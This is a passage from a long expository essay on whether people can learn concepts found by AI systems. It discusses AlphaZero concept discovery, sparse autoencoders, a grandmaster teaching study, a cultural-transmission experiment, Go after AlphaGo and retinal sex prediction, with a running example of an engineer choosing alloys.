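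*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to look in the later layers. The researchers studied another chess program, which plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift toward alien representations. It could also mean that the deeper layers drop concepts that have already been used and keep only the information needed to pick a move.

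### Two filters

The first filter tests *teachability*, which is how much a learner who lacks the concept improves on unseen cases after studying *prototypes*. Prototypes are examples that show the concept strongly, in this case positions where the chosen line scores at least as high on the concept vector as the rejected line at every step. The learner is an earlier AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that can already play chess. Schut and colleagues use the latest saved copy that agrees with the finished program about the best move in these positions less than 20% of the time. They train it to match the finished program's policy on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest.

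The copy that studied prototypes might improve only because it got better at chess in general, so they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy that studied prototypes learned the concept faster. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought it to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. But it also improved more on random positions than the copy trained on them. The prototypes were evidently good training for chess in general, so some of the improvement may have had little to do with the concept.

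This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, some of them possibly because no saved copy was weak enough at the concept to serve as the learner. The paper gives the figure where it explains the choice of copy, and it doesn't report how many concepts a copy was trained on but failed to learn.

The second filter tests novelty. Schut and colleagues take the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games and in human games, and try to rebuild the concept vector from each set. The novelty score is

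(error with *k* directions from human games) − (error with *k* directions from AlphaZero's games).

Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8), human games vary mostly in the first activation, and AlphaZero's vary mostly in the second. One direction from the human games can rebuild only (0.6, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.64. One direction from AlphaZero's games rebuilds (0, 0.8), which leaves 0.36. The score is the difference, 0.28. A concept passes if its score is positive for every value of *k* tested. Using the same *k* for both sets keeps the score from being positive just because AlphaZero's games have more directions.

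The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes it may still occur in human games. In the example, human games might also vary in the second activation, but less. The comparison probably favours the vectors, since they came from AlphaZero's games.

If 2.4% of candidates pass the teachability filter and 72.9% of those pass the novelty filter, then about 1.7% pass both (0.024 × 0.729), or 17 to 18 out of every 1,000.

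People might still be able to learn some of the other 98%, because no human took part in either filter. The copy of AlphaZero learns only by adjusting its weights to match the teacher's moves. A person can also ask why a natural-looking move fails, or notice that a position resembles a famous game, and so might learn a concept that the copy couldn't. Conversely, the copy has the same design as its teacher, so it may easily learn things that no grandmaster would. The concepts that failed the novelty test looked too much like human play, which if anything should make them easier to teach.

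The surviving concepts have no names or descriptions. To get some idea of what one of them meant, Schut and colleagues used a graph to link it to known concepts, namely White's control of space and recapturing pieces. These links are clues to when the concept matters, but someone who knew only this could not apply it.

### Sparse autoencoders

The AlphaZero method needs a system that ranks alternatives. A *sparse autoencoder* needs only activations. It is a second network that converts the first network's activations into a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Its training minimises

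‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where x is the original activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version and z is the list of features. A larger λ means fewer active features. If one feature becomes active for texts about the Byzantine Empire, researchers can discover this by reading the texts, even if they never thought of looking for Byzantium.

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss two large evaluations in which simpler methods matched or beat them. In one, across 113 classification tasks, a classifier that used the autoencoder's features did no better than one that used the original activations. Peng and colleagues point out that researchers chose the concepts for these tests in advance, and argue that autoencoders are much more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to specify. In one of their examples, a language model had written a line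 of verse ending in "grab it". Its feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the next line, which showed that it was planning the rhyme.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher could not have named the relevant concept beforehand, which is a weaker sense than the engineer's problem requires. An analysis of headlines might show that surprise attracts readers, but everybody already knows what surprise is. The usual procedure also favours familiar concepts. A language model describes what a feature's strongest examples have in common, and researchers test the description by checking whether it picks out the same texts. A feature that existing words don't fit would get a poor description, and the researchers would probably discard it, even if it was the alloy pattern the engineer needed.

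A medical study comes closer to her situation, because the model learned from measurements. Researchers at Goodfire examined how Pleiades, a model trained on DNA data, detects Alzheimer's disease from blood. They identified the way the DNA breaks into fragments as a new class of marker for the disease. They used it to build a classifier that people can understand, which did better than previously reported classes of marker on a separate group of patients. The distinction was new, but once the researchers had isolated it, they could describe it in terms biologists already used.

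It can be hard to tell whether a feature belongs to the system or to the autoencoder. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's paper on this problem, "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". Cammarata would avoid the problem by studying neurons directly, though someone would still have to find the combination of neurons that makes up the pattern.

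*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) combined an autoencoder with the comparison of chosen and rejected lines, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The training encouraged the autoencoder to put what the two lines share into one group of features and what distinguishes them into another. Ideally, the shared features would then be no use for telling chosen lines from rejected ones. The separation hardly worked, because a simple classifier given that task scored 0.57 with the distinguishing features and 0.54 with the shared ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5 if both kinds of line are equally common. Those figures come from the paper's table, but according to its text, the shared features did better.

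### When two readings disagree

Schut and colleagues could discard 98% of their candidates because they would accept any new concepts. The engineer needs a particular concept. Her advantage is that her system already has two readings that disagree about 60 alloys, and she can use that disagreement as Schut and colleagues used rejected lines in chess.

The 60 disputed alloys lack the pattern, so only one reading approves them. The system can compare them with alloys that both readings approve, which all have the pattern, and look for the sparsest vector that scores this second group higher. This doesn't require knowing which reading is right, but the two groups must be alike in other ways. If the second group happened to be cheaper, for instance, the vector might measure price instead. So the system should pair each disputed alloy with one that both readings approve and that has similar strength,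 cost and composition.

A vector can separate the two groups without meaning anything. If a layer has 5,000 activations, some vector will almost certainly separate any 60 of the 120 alloys from the other 60, even if the split is random. The system should therefore find the vector using 40 of the 60 pairs and test it on the other 20. A meaningless vector would put the right alloy first in about half of those 20 pairs, and would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts.

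The filters would also change, to test whether the concept is new to this engineer rather than to humanity. The 60 disputed alloys and their partners can serve as teaching examples, so nobody has to search a large collection of games for prototypes.

Getting the second reading is harder, because a trained system usually has a single set of weights and gives one verdict on each alloy. The system could train several classifiers that all fit the engineer's 20 examples and look for cases where they disagree, much as Schut and colleagues looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to find differences between versions of a language model. Peng and colleagues describe one such study, in which the larger of two models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

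### Whether the system uses what the vector measures

The readings may differ in more than one respect. Perhaps 35 of the disputed alloys lack the crystal pattern and the other 25 have some unrelated flaw. A single vector would then combine the two differences. Schut and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in chess, where they look for one concept behind each plan, although a plan may involve several. Suppose a plan always raises one activation by 2 and another by 2.1. The sparsest vector uses only the second, even if AlphaZero's choice depended on both. Sparsity also favours concepts that depend on a few neurons, so the method might well miss a pattern spread across 300.

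Searching for a single direction might also miss concepts that don't lie along a straight line. A single direction can only run from less to more, whereas the days of the week form a circle, which takes at least two numbers to represent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) cites a paper called *Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear*. Schut and colleagues acknowledge they may have overlooked such concepts. They defend the assumption that concepts are linear by noting that linear methods have recovered a wide range of complex concepts from networks, including the standard chess ideas in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. But success with familiar concepts is weak evidence about how networks represent concepts people lack.

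The most serious risk for the engineer is a vector that separates the readings well but measures something that doesn't affect the system's verdicts. Suppose that slow cooling produces the crystal pattern and also leaves a thicker layer of oxide on the metal. A vector for oxide would pass the test on the 20 spare pairs. The engineer would learn to recognise thick oxide, decide that she didn't care about it, and tell the system to ignore the difference between the readings. But it is the crystals that stop her cables from cracking. The teachability test would not catch the mistake, because a student could learn to recognise oxide as easily as crystals.

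Developers can check for this by interfering with the system. They can remove the vector's direction from each alloy's activations, replacing z with

z − ((v · z) / (v · v)) v,

and see whether the readings still disagree about the 60. If the disagreement disappears, and removing random directions has no such effect, the verdicts probably depend on what the vector measures or on something closely entangled with it. Unlike amplification in chess, this doesn't require anyone to recognise the concept, because the developers only have to count verdicts. If the disagreement remains, the vector may measure a by-product like oxide, or the network may hold the same information in a second place.

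## Teaching by example: four chess grandmasters

Suppose developers have found the vector behind the 60 disputed alloys and checked that it affects the verdicts. The system can now show the engineer the alloys in which the pattern is strongest, next to similar ones that lack it. According to the second premise of the pessimistic argument, she couldn't learn the concept this way in the time available. Schut and colleagues tried a similar method with four of the best chess players in the world, using only examples to teach them the AlphaZero concepts that had passed their filters.

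### How the teaching worked

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the four players: Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Dommaraju Gukesh, who won that title in 2024; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world champion at blitz, a fast form of chess. Schut and colleagues published the players' scores without their names.

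Each player began with a set of positions, choosing a move in each and writing down their reasoning. They then saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred line and a few alternatives. Finally, they tried a set of new positions based on the same concepts. The positions were divided at random between the first and last sets. Each set had 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts, and every player studied different concepts. The players never saw a name or description of a concept, or a label showing which positions belonged together.

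According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the players worked at home, with two hours for the first set, one hour for the solutions and two hours for the last set. That is 15 to 20 minutes of teaching per concept, so an engineer would easily have time for similar teaching before building a bridge. An answer counted as wrong if the player chose AlphaZero's move for the wrong reasons. This rule guards against lucky guesses, but it required someone to judge whether a player's reasons fitted a move that came with no explanation.

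### The scores

All four players did better on the last set than on the first:

| Player | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| Total (derived) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

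The preprint gave only percentages, and the 2025 journal version added the counts. The two versions differ slightly on the fourth player. The journal version lists 15 puzzles in the last set but a rise of only 6 points. That rise would fit a score of 7 out of 16, which matches the preprint's 44%.

The players' combined score nearly doubled, but the uncertainty is large. A player's answers aren't independent, because a good day or an easy concept affects several at once. Treating each player's rise as a single measurement allows for this, and gives an average rise of 23 points with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 45. The session's true effect could therefore be almost nothing or much larger than the measured rise. Treating every answer as independent would narrow the interval to between 4 and 40 points.

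Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. On average, players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept, out of four. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average and call the rise statistically significant.

That standard error looks too small. The players solved 11 more puzzles overall and lost at least one on each of the two concepts where their scores fell, so they must have gained at least 13 on the eight where their scores rose. Even if those gains were spread as evenly as possible, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.32. The 95% interval would then be about 0.15 to 1.54 extra puzzles per concept, which only just excludes zero. Schut and colleagues may have used another formula, but 13 concepts are too few for a precise estimate. If scores on the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more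 would have risen about 5% of the time.

### Provoking a pawn

On one of the concepts where scores improved, a player solved none of four puzzles before teaching and two of four after it. In one puzzle from the first set, this player moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that follows the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the centre.

AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, to g5. Black chases it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the same as if the bishop had gone straight there, except that one of the pawns that will shelter Black's king has moved forward one square.

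A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White is better because Black's king is exposed with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but using it to prepare a queen sacrifice whose benefits come much later is unusual.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one line, five moves later, it pushes a pawn in front of its king to b4 and lets Black take it. This wins space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black, but it breaks two rules players learn early, to keep the king safe and not to give pieces away. The player missed this plan too. After seeing the solution, they explained that the queen move stops an enemy knight from advancing, protects a pawn and prepares the push to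 b4, which they called "not natural".

It's hard to say what the player learned from these examples. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit many good chess moves, and they admit it may not be clear what the two positions have in common.

The improvement might also be luck. Suppose the player would have solved exactly two of the eight puzzles with or without teaching. Of the 28 possible pairs, 6 have both puzzles in the last set, so a score of 0 followed by 2 would happen about one time in five without any learning. This concept was also one of 13, and Schut and colleagues presented it as an example of success.

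### Space before material

The preprint also describes a concept that a player did not learn. It seems to involve preferring space (roughly how much of the board a side controls) to material (the total value of its pieces). The example is a4, which pushes a pawn up the edge of the board.

This could plausibly be hard to pick up because a player can count material at a glance, whereas extra space might take 20 moves to make a difference. Four examples might not be enough to persuade someone who has been counting pieces since childhood. But the plans behind the moves to g5 and d2 also give up material for long-term gains, and the graph that Schut and colleagues used to interpret that concept linked it to space. With so few puzzles for each concept, luck could explain why a player seemed to learn one and not the other.

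The journal version leaves the a4 example out of its main text, though it reports that scores fell on two concepts. In most other respects it is more cautious than the preprint. Its abstract, on the Oxford group's page for the paper, calls the experiment a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept. The text says that statistical conclusions would require a larger study, and adds a warning that the players might have improved for a reason unrelated to the concepts.

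### Improvement without learning the concept

The players may have learned only what kind of puzzle they were solving. After a dozen solutions in which the natural move is wrong, a player will start to look for strange moves. Suppose a player has narrowed a position down to one natural move and two strange ones, one of which is AlphaZero's choice. If they have learned only to distrust the natural move, they will be right half the time, close to the 47% that the four players scored together. The rule about reasons would exclude some of these guesses, but a grandmaster can find a respectable reason for most plausible moves.

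Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the improvement. They argue that it should matter less for top players, who routinely look for surprising ideas. That is reasonable, but the players already had this habit before the teaching, when they solved only a quarter of the puzzles.

A comparison group would have helped to settle the matter, but the grandmasters, unlike the copies of AlphaZero in the teachability test, had none. Finding more world champions would have been difficult, but the researchers could have tested the same four on an extra concept, by including puzzles on it in both sets of puzzles and never showing the players the solutions. If scores had risen just as much on that concept, the improvement would have had little to do with the particular concepts taught.

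*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a more careful design for a simpler chess lesson, about two standard attacks called forks and pins. All the learners see good moves that a program recommends. Some get no explanation, some get a placebo explanation, and some get a useful one. If the last group does best on later puzzles, neither the practice nor the mere presence of an explanation can account for their advantage.

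### Which concepts and which learners

An answer to a puzzle counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero, so the puzzles had no independent answer key. AlphaZero is extremely strong, but *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) points out that strong play doesn't imply perfect play, and The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's new chess engine beats its famous AlphaZero* describes a later system that combines several versions of AlphaZero and beats the original. The grandmasters may therefore have become better at predicting AlphaZero without becoming better at chess. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the examples can help grandmasters improve their own play, but the study didn't measure that.

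Agreement with the machine is still close to what the engineer needs, because she has to see the distinction her system draws before she can decide whether she cares about it. Recognising the pattern would be useful to her even if the system were wrong that it matters.

The results are harder to generalise to other concepts, because all 13 had already passed the teachability and novelty filters, which few candidates did. Even if the players learned all eight concepts on which they improved, this shows only that people can learn some machine concepts, not that they could learn one picked at random or the one the engineer needs.

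The learners were exceptional too, all in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Schut and colleagues chose them because they expected that only people who already knew nearly everything humans know about chess could learn new concepts. They add that other learners might need different teaching. The engineer is an expert in her own field, but few operators will be among the best in the world at the tasks they hand over.

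Chess also suits this method unusually well. A grandmaster who doubts that the bishop belongs on g5 can play through AlphaZero's line, try other replies and see White come out ahead. The line doesn't state the concept, but it gives the player a reason to take the move seriously. An engineer looking at two microscope photographs can't test them this way. Even if the pattern prevents cracks in the fortieth year, she can see a difference between the photographs but not why it matters.

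An hour of silent study is far from the best way to teach. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. They also think more time might have led to deeper insights.

### New concepts or new priorities

Schut and colleagues suggest reasons why the players still missed puzzles after the teaching. Some puzzles may have been harder than others, and some concepts may be harder to teach. They also suspect that players overthought some puzzles, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it.

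A player who considers the right move and rejects it must have some grasp of the idea behind it. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero and human players may start with different assumptions about which familiar ideas matter in a position. For example, human players learn to value material highly, while AlphaZero gives it less weight. Schut and colleagues also define superhuman knowledge to include new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, as well as knowledge that humans don't have at all. So the study can succeed by its own definition even if no player learns a concept they lacked.

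*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers the simpler explanation that the grandmasters couldn't calculate far enough. Players often spot a familiar idea on the board but reject it because they miss a critical move later on. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation well. Every grandmaster knows about provoking weaknesses, but to see why it works here, a player has to notice that a queen sacrifice several moves later succeeds only if Black's pawn has moved.

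Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) provide indirect support in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*. They gave language models 100 chess puzzles, sometimes with accurate keywords for the relevant ideas, such as "fork" or "king safety". The keywords alone usually helped little, because they don't specify which moves to play. A player can therefore have the right concept and still fail the puzzle, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that they lack the concept.

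To separate these explanations better, the researchers could mix positions from two of AlphaZero's concepts and ask players to sort them into two groups. Players who had learned the concepts should do better after seeing examples, whereas players who had only learned to calculate further or care less about material might not. Players could also repeat the original puzzles with a program that checks their calculations but doesn't suggest moves. If that alone closed the gap, they had not been missing a concept.

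If the players gained new concepts, the study is direct but weak evidence against the second premise. If they only changed their priorities or saw more consequences, it provides little evidence about whether people can learn concepts they lack. In that case, though, these chess examples may not contain concept gaps, since a system could ask a player in ordinary words how much material they would give up for more space.

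### Repeating the experiment

Nobody seems to have repeated the grandmaster experiment. AlphaZero's code is proprietary, and Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. But they published all the puzzles, so other researchers could repeat the teaching with more players and a comparison group. Those researchers could also look for new concepts using the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, for which Poupart has released code.

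Newer work has moved from unexplained examples towards explanations. Cui and colleagues compared people who solved puzzles without guidance with people given a strategy written by a person or a machine, and report that the machine-written descriptions were useful. But a description can tell someone how to play one puzzle without teaching them anything they can use in the next. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, automatically score explanations by whether their ideas carry over to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly poorly when just asked to explain a move, but their average score nearly tripled with a method that looks for properties present after one move and not after another. This kind of score would be a useful check on the vague description of the concept behind the moves to g5 and d2, which may not help anyone find the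 right move in a new position.

Another test could use Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Lomasov and colleagues have built a set of 240 Chess960 positions to test whether a chess program's grasp of six familiar concepts goes beyond memorisation. A similar set could test whether people's grasp of AlphaZero's new concepts does too. AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 comes on move nine, when grandmasters are often still following openings they know by heart. If the grandmasters in the study learned only what to do in that kind of opening, the lesson would help them little in Chess960.

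## What people learn, what they can put into words, and what lasts

The grandmaster study had only four learners, all exceptional, and no comparison group. A larger experiment has since tested ordinary people and included a comparison group.

### Losing points to win more

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to play a short online game. The player travels around a network of 12 stops. Following a link from one stop to another can add points, cost points or leave the score unchanged. Players get ten moves and see only the links from stops they have already reached. The tempting way to play is to take the largest gain on offer, which earns at most 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. Some links are worth 400 points, but the way to them always runs through at least three losses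 of 50. A perfect game therefore earns

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points.

A simple learning program can discover this through practice alone. It played thousands of rounds in the five minutes that people had to try six networks. It first learned to take the largest gain, as people do, and only later learned that the losses were worth taking.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, trained programs took three of the eight places in the first generation. The other 15 contained only people. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were programs. The learner watched the chosen player solve a network, repeated the moves and then tried the same network alone. After four rounds of this, the learner solved four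 new networks, where a memorised route was no help. These solutions served as demonstrations for the next generation. Half of the participants finished the session in under 14 minutes.

In the populations without programs, one person out of 600 found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that started with programs, at least one person in the next generation learned it. Nine of the 15 kept it in every later generation, long after the programs had gone. This count is generous because a generation qualified if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, even if the other seven had learned nothing.

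Average scores are a better measure of how much of the learning lasted. Right after the programs left, the populations that had learned from them led by about 405 points per game (roughly 1,887 against 1,482). Three generations later, they led by 229 points (1,815 against 1,586). More than half of the narrowing came from the other populations improving, so the populations that had learned from the programs lost what they had learned only slowly.

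It does not always last even that long. An earlier experiment, reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), found that people would copy a program's better solutions. But the people who came after them did not adopt the strategy, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's project page, *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*.

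The effect in the 2025 experiment is too large to put down to luck, but it is weaker evidence about concept gaps. The players already knew that accepting a loss now can be worth it for a later gain, but didn't suspect that this applied to the game. As with some of the chess puzzles, they may have learned a new priority rather than a new concept.

### Doing it and saying it

The players also described their strategy in two written notes, one before learning from somebody else and one after. Three people who didn't know which population a note came from checked whether it mentioned taking losses on purpose. In the populations that began with programs, the share of notes that mentioned this rose from 2.7% to 39.8%, and it stayed between about 30% and 50% in each generation. In the other populations, it went from 1.7% to 1.9%.

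The next generation saw only the moves, not these notes, so each generation had to describe the strategy in its own words. The notes are therefore better evidence of understanding than a score would be, because a player who had only copied moves would have no particular reason to mention losses.

A note counts as mentioning the strategy even if it doesn't explain why the strategy works. One player explained that three early losses put you in a position to collect 400 points on each of the seven remaining moves. The count also includes the note from the one person who found the strategy unaided, who wrote only of trying to "keep losing" until a thicker green line appeared.

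The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to make the strategy learnable. In the first, people who watched the strategy could not repeat it. In the second, the researchers also gave it to participants in writing, but only four out of ten could reproduce it, either in play or in words. In a later round, three out of ten understood it but struggled to carry it out. Evidently, people can be told a rule, even one this simple, and still be unable to use it.

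The ninth round had a different problem. In some networks, later gains did not make up for the losses. This confused the learners, and only seven in 20 picked up the strategy. The researchers removed such networks, about 9% of all those they had generated, and in the last round nine in 20 copied the strategy without a mistake.

That was a sensible way to get a clear result, but it also removed the only test of whether players knew when the strategy applies. In the remaining networks, someone who takes every loss on principle plays just like someone who takes losses to reach the big rewards. In the networks that were removed, the second player might have noticed that the big rewards did not appear and changed strategy. An engineer who had learned that the crystal pattern is good, but not what it is good for, would be like the first player and might insist on using it where it isn't needed,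 such as in a garden fence.

### The advantage nobody can see

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery changes how people solve problems only if it meets three conditions. It must be something people rarely find by themselves, because otherwise the machine adds nothing. People must be able to learn it and pass it on. It must also be visibly better than what they already do.

In the experiment, the displayed scores met the last condition. In the generation after the programs, 90% of players chose a program as their teacher, based only on its average score. The researchers also ran a computer simulation with and without this information. When simulated learners copied the best of five candidates, they kept strategies that only machines were likely to find. When they copied a candidate at random, adding machines to the first generation made almost no lasting difference.

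The engineer has no such score, because any advantage of the pattern might take forty years to appear. If she and the system already agreed on how to measure a good alloy, and one reading did visibly better by that measure, the system could usually adopt that reading without asking her. Its remaining queries are mostly about what should count as better. So people in this experiment learned best from machines under conditions where a system would have little need to ask.

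Teaching could still work despite this. Players used the scores to decide whom to copy, but an engineer learning from her system doesn't need to choose a teacher. The scores also gave players a reason to put up with the losses, which is harder to replace. Without a similar reason, she might learn to see the pattern and still not know whether she wants it.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for about ten years, with far more at stake than a small bonus payment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021.

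The researchers judged each move by having a superhuman program estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have played. If the program's move gives a 54% chance and the player's gives 51%, the player has lost three percentage points. A smaller loss means a better decision. They measured a game's novelty by how early it departed from every previous game on record, with earlier departures counting as more novel. Both decision quality and novelty rose after superhuman programs arrived, and novel moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

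The timing suggests that the programs were responsible. According to *Computers and chess masters*, which reviews several such studies, decision quality hardly changed until a free program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in under two years. Younger players gained the most. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to these programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

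This is good evidence that people learned something from the programs, but it leaves open what they learned. Suppose a professional memorises the first 30 moves of an opening that the programs like. The moves score very well for quality because a similar program grades them, and they count as novel because no human has played them before. A professional who worked out why the opening is good would leave exactly the same record. Memory should fail sooner than understanding when an opponent does something unexpected, so later moves are more informative, but they still don't show the player's reasoning. Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation explanation in five ways and concluded that it can't be the only explanation, but how much of the improvement it accounts for is still unclear. To find out, researchers could give players positions in which the memorised move is wrong and ask them why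 it is wrong.

Even with AlphaGo's move 37, part of the lesson was easy to put into words. Go players learn to play a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind says that players now consider such a move reasonable. Anyone can learn from one sentence that a fifth-line shoulder hit is sometimes good, but most of the skill is knowing when to play it, which that sentence doesn't explain.

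Silver also says that professionals now study corner patterns invented by a later program, AlphaGo Zero, and that these have become the norm in top-level games. That may overstate how alien the new play is. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) compares 31,559 recent games between humans with centuries of earlier ones. Brinkmann and colleagues cite this work as evidence of subtler shifts, which look less alien against the longer history. The new habits have lasted for years, but Go players have had the programs available the whole time, unlike the people who had to solve the reward networks without a machine's help. Nobody knows how well Go players would preserve these ideas without the programs.

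### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They had no reason to think that these photographs showed whether a patient was a man or a woman. Then Poplin, Corrado and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and predicted sex with an area under the curve of 0.97. This means that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an area under the curve of 0.93 and correctly classified 78.6% of photographs from an outside source.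 They noted that clinicians were unaware of any distinct difference between men's and women's retinas.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to teach experts a distinction in pictures that they look at every day. A machine could detect the distinction and the experts could not, which makes this case closer to the engineer's position than any game.

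They first trained their own network on a few thousand photographs. They then studied maps of the regions that affected its output, and photographs altered to make the network classify them as more male or more female. From these they guessed at 14 differences between men's and women's retinas and measured each on 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another 400. On average, men's retinas had longer blood vessels, with more branches and more junctions. Vessels also covered more of the upper quarter nearest the temple, and the ring around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

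Then 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs looked at 100 pairs and tried to pick out the man's eye. Neither group did significantly better than guessing. Both groups had a lesson of about 15 minutes, which described and illustrated the differences and gave them 50 practice pairs with the answers. Afterwards, both were right about 66% of the time.

The area under the curve also measures how well someone or something chooses from pairs, so results for people and networks can go in the same table. The formula in the table comes from earlier work on young adults, which *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes. It combines measurements that doctors already knew how to make.

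| Who or what judged the photographs | Correct choices from a pair |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before the lesson | 51.6% |
| Beginners before the lesson | 52.0% |
| Ophthalmologists after the lesson | 65.9% |
| Beginners after the lesson | 66.2% |
| Network used to prepare the lesson (two test sets) | 65.8% and 72.8% |
| Formula using known measurements | 77.9% |
| Network of Poplin and colleagues | 97% |

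The comparison is rough, because the photographs differ from row to row. Delavari and colleagues also warn that the formula's developers tried about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for chance findings. Even so, the lesson brought people close to the level of the network behind it, and about a third of the way from guessing to the best network. Much of what that network picks up has no name yet. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind such predictions as elusive.

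The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage over the beginners. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the sexing of day-old chicks, a job that professionals spend years learning. In a study by Biederman and Shiffrar, beginners who were told about one simple feature quickly did about as well as the professionals. Finding the feature may be the hard part, and teaching it can then be quick. That is encouraging for the engineer, provided someone can find a feature simple enough to describe.

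It is less certain whether the description taught people the distinction here. The five differences are small, and men and women overlap a great deal on all of them. If the five measurements are independent and have bell-shaped distributions, with differences the size of those in the 400 photographs, someone who measured all five perfectly would choose correctly about 65% of the time. People did slightly better than that by eye. Perhaps their test photographs showed the differences more clearly, or perhaps they learned something from the practice pairs that nobody had described to them and that they could not have described themselves. Testing one group that saw only the practice pairs and another that heard only the description would have helped settle this.

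The lesson also doesn't show that people learned the network's own distinction. Men and women differ in these five ways, but the network may rely mainly on other differences, just as the alloy system may respond to crystals while the engineer learns to spot oxide. All five concern things that doctors could already see, such as blood vessels, though the connection with sex was new to them.

It is also unclear how long the skill lasted, because the study reports no later test. During the practice pairs, the ophthalmologists were right 74% of the time and the beginners 80%, but both groups fell to about 66% once they stopped getting the answers. Nobody seems to have repeated the training since, and the 2025 paper *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* still describes ophthalmologists as unable to detect sex better than chance.

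### What an answer requires

These studies involve three abilities that don't always go together: sorting cases correctly, stating the rule, and knowing when the rule applies and what depends on it. Professional chick sexers could sort chicks long before anyone gave them a simple rule. People often call this *tacit* knowledge, meaning that someone can use a distinction without being able to explain it. Some players in the pilots understood the strategy but couldn't carry it out.

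The engineer doesn't need to state the rule if she can recognise the pattern and knows what it does for a cable, because she can point to the group of alloys she means. Stating it would help other people check what she had learned. If she said "the ones with the thick oxide", they would see her mistake at once. But developers could also catch that mistake by checking whether she picks alloys with thick oxide and no pattern.

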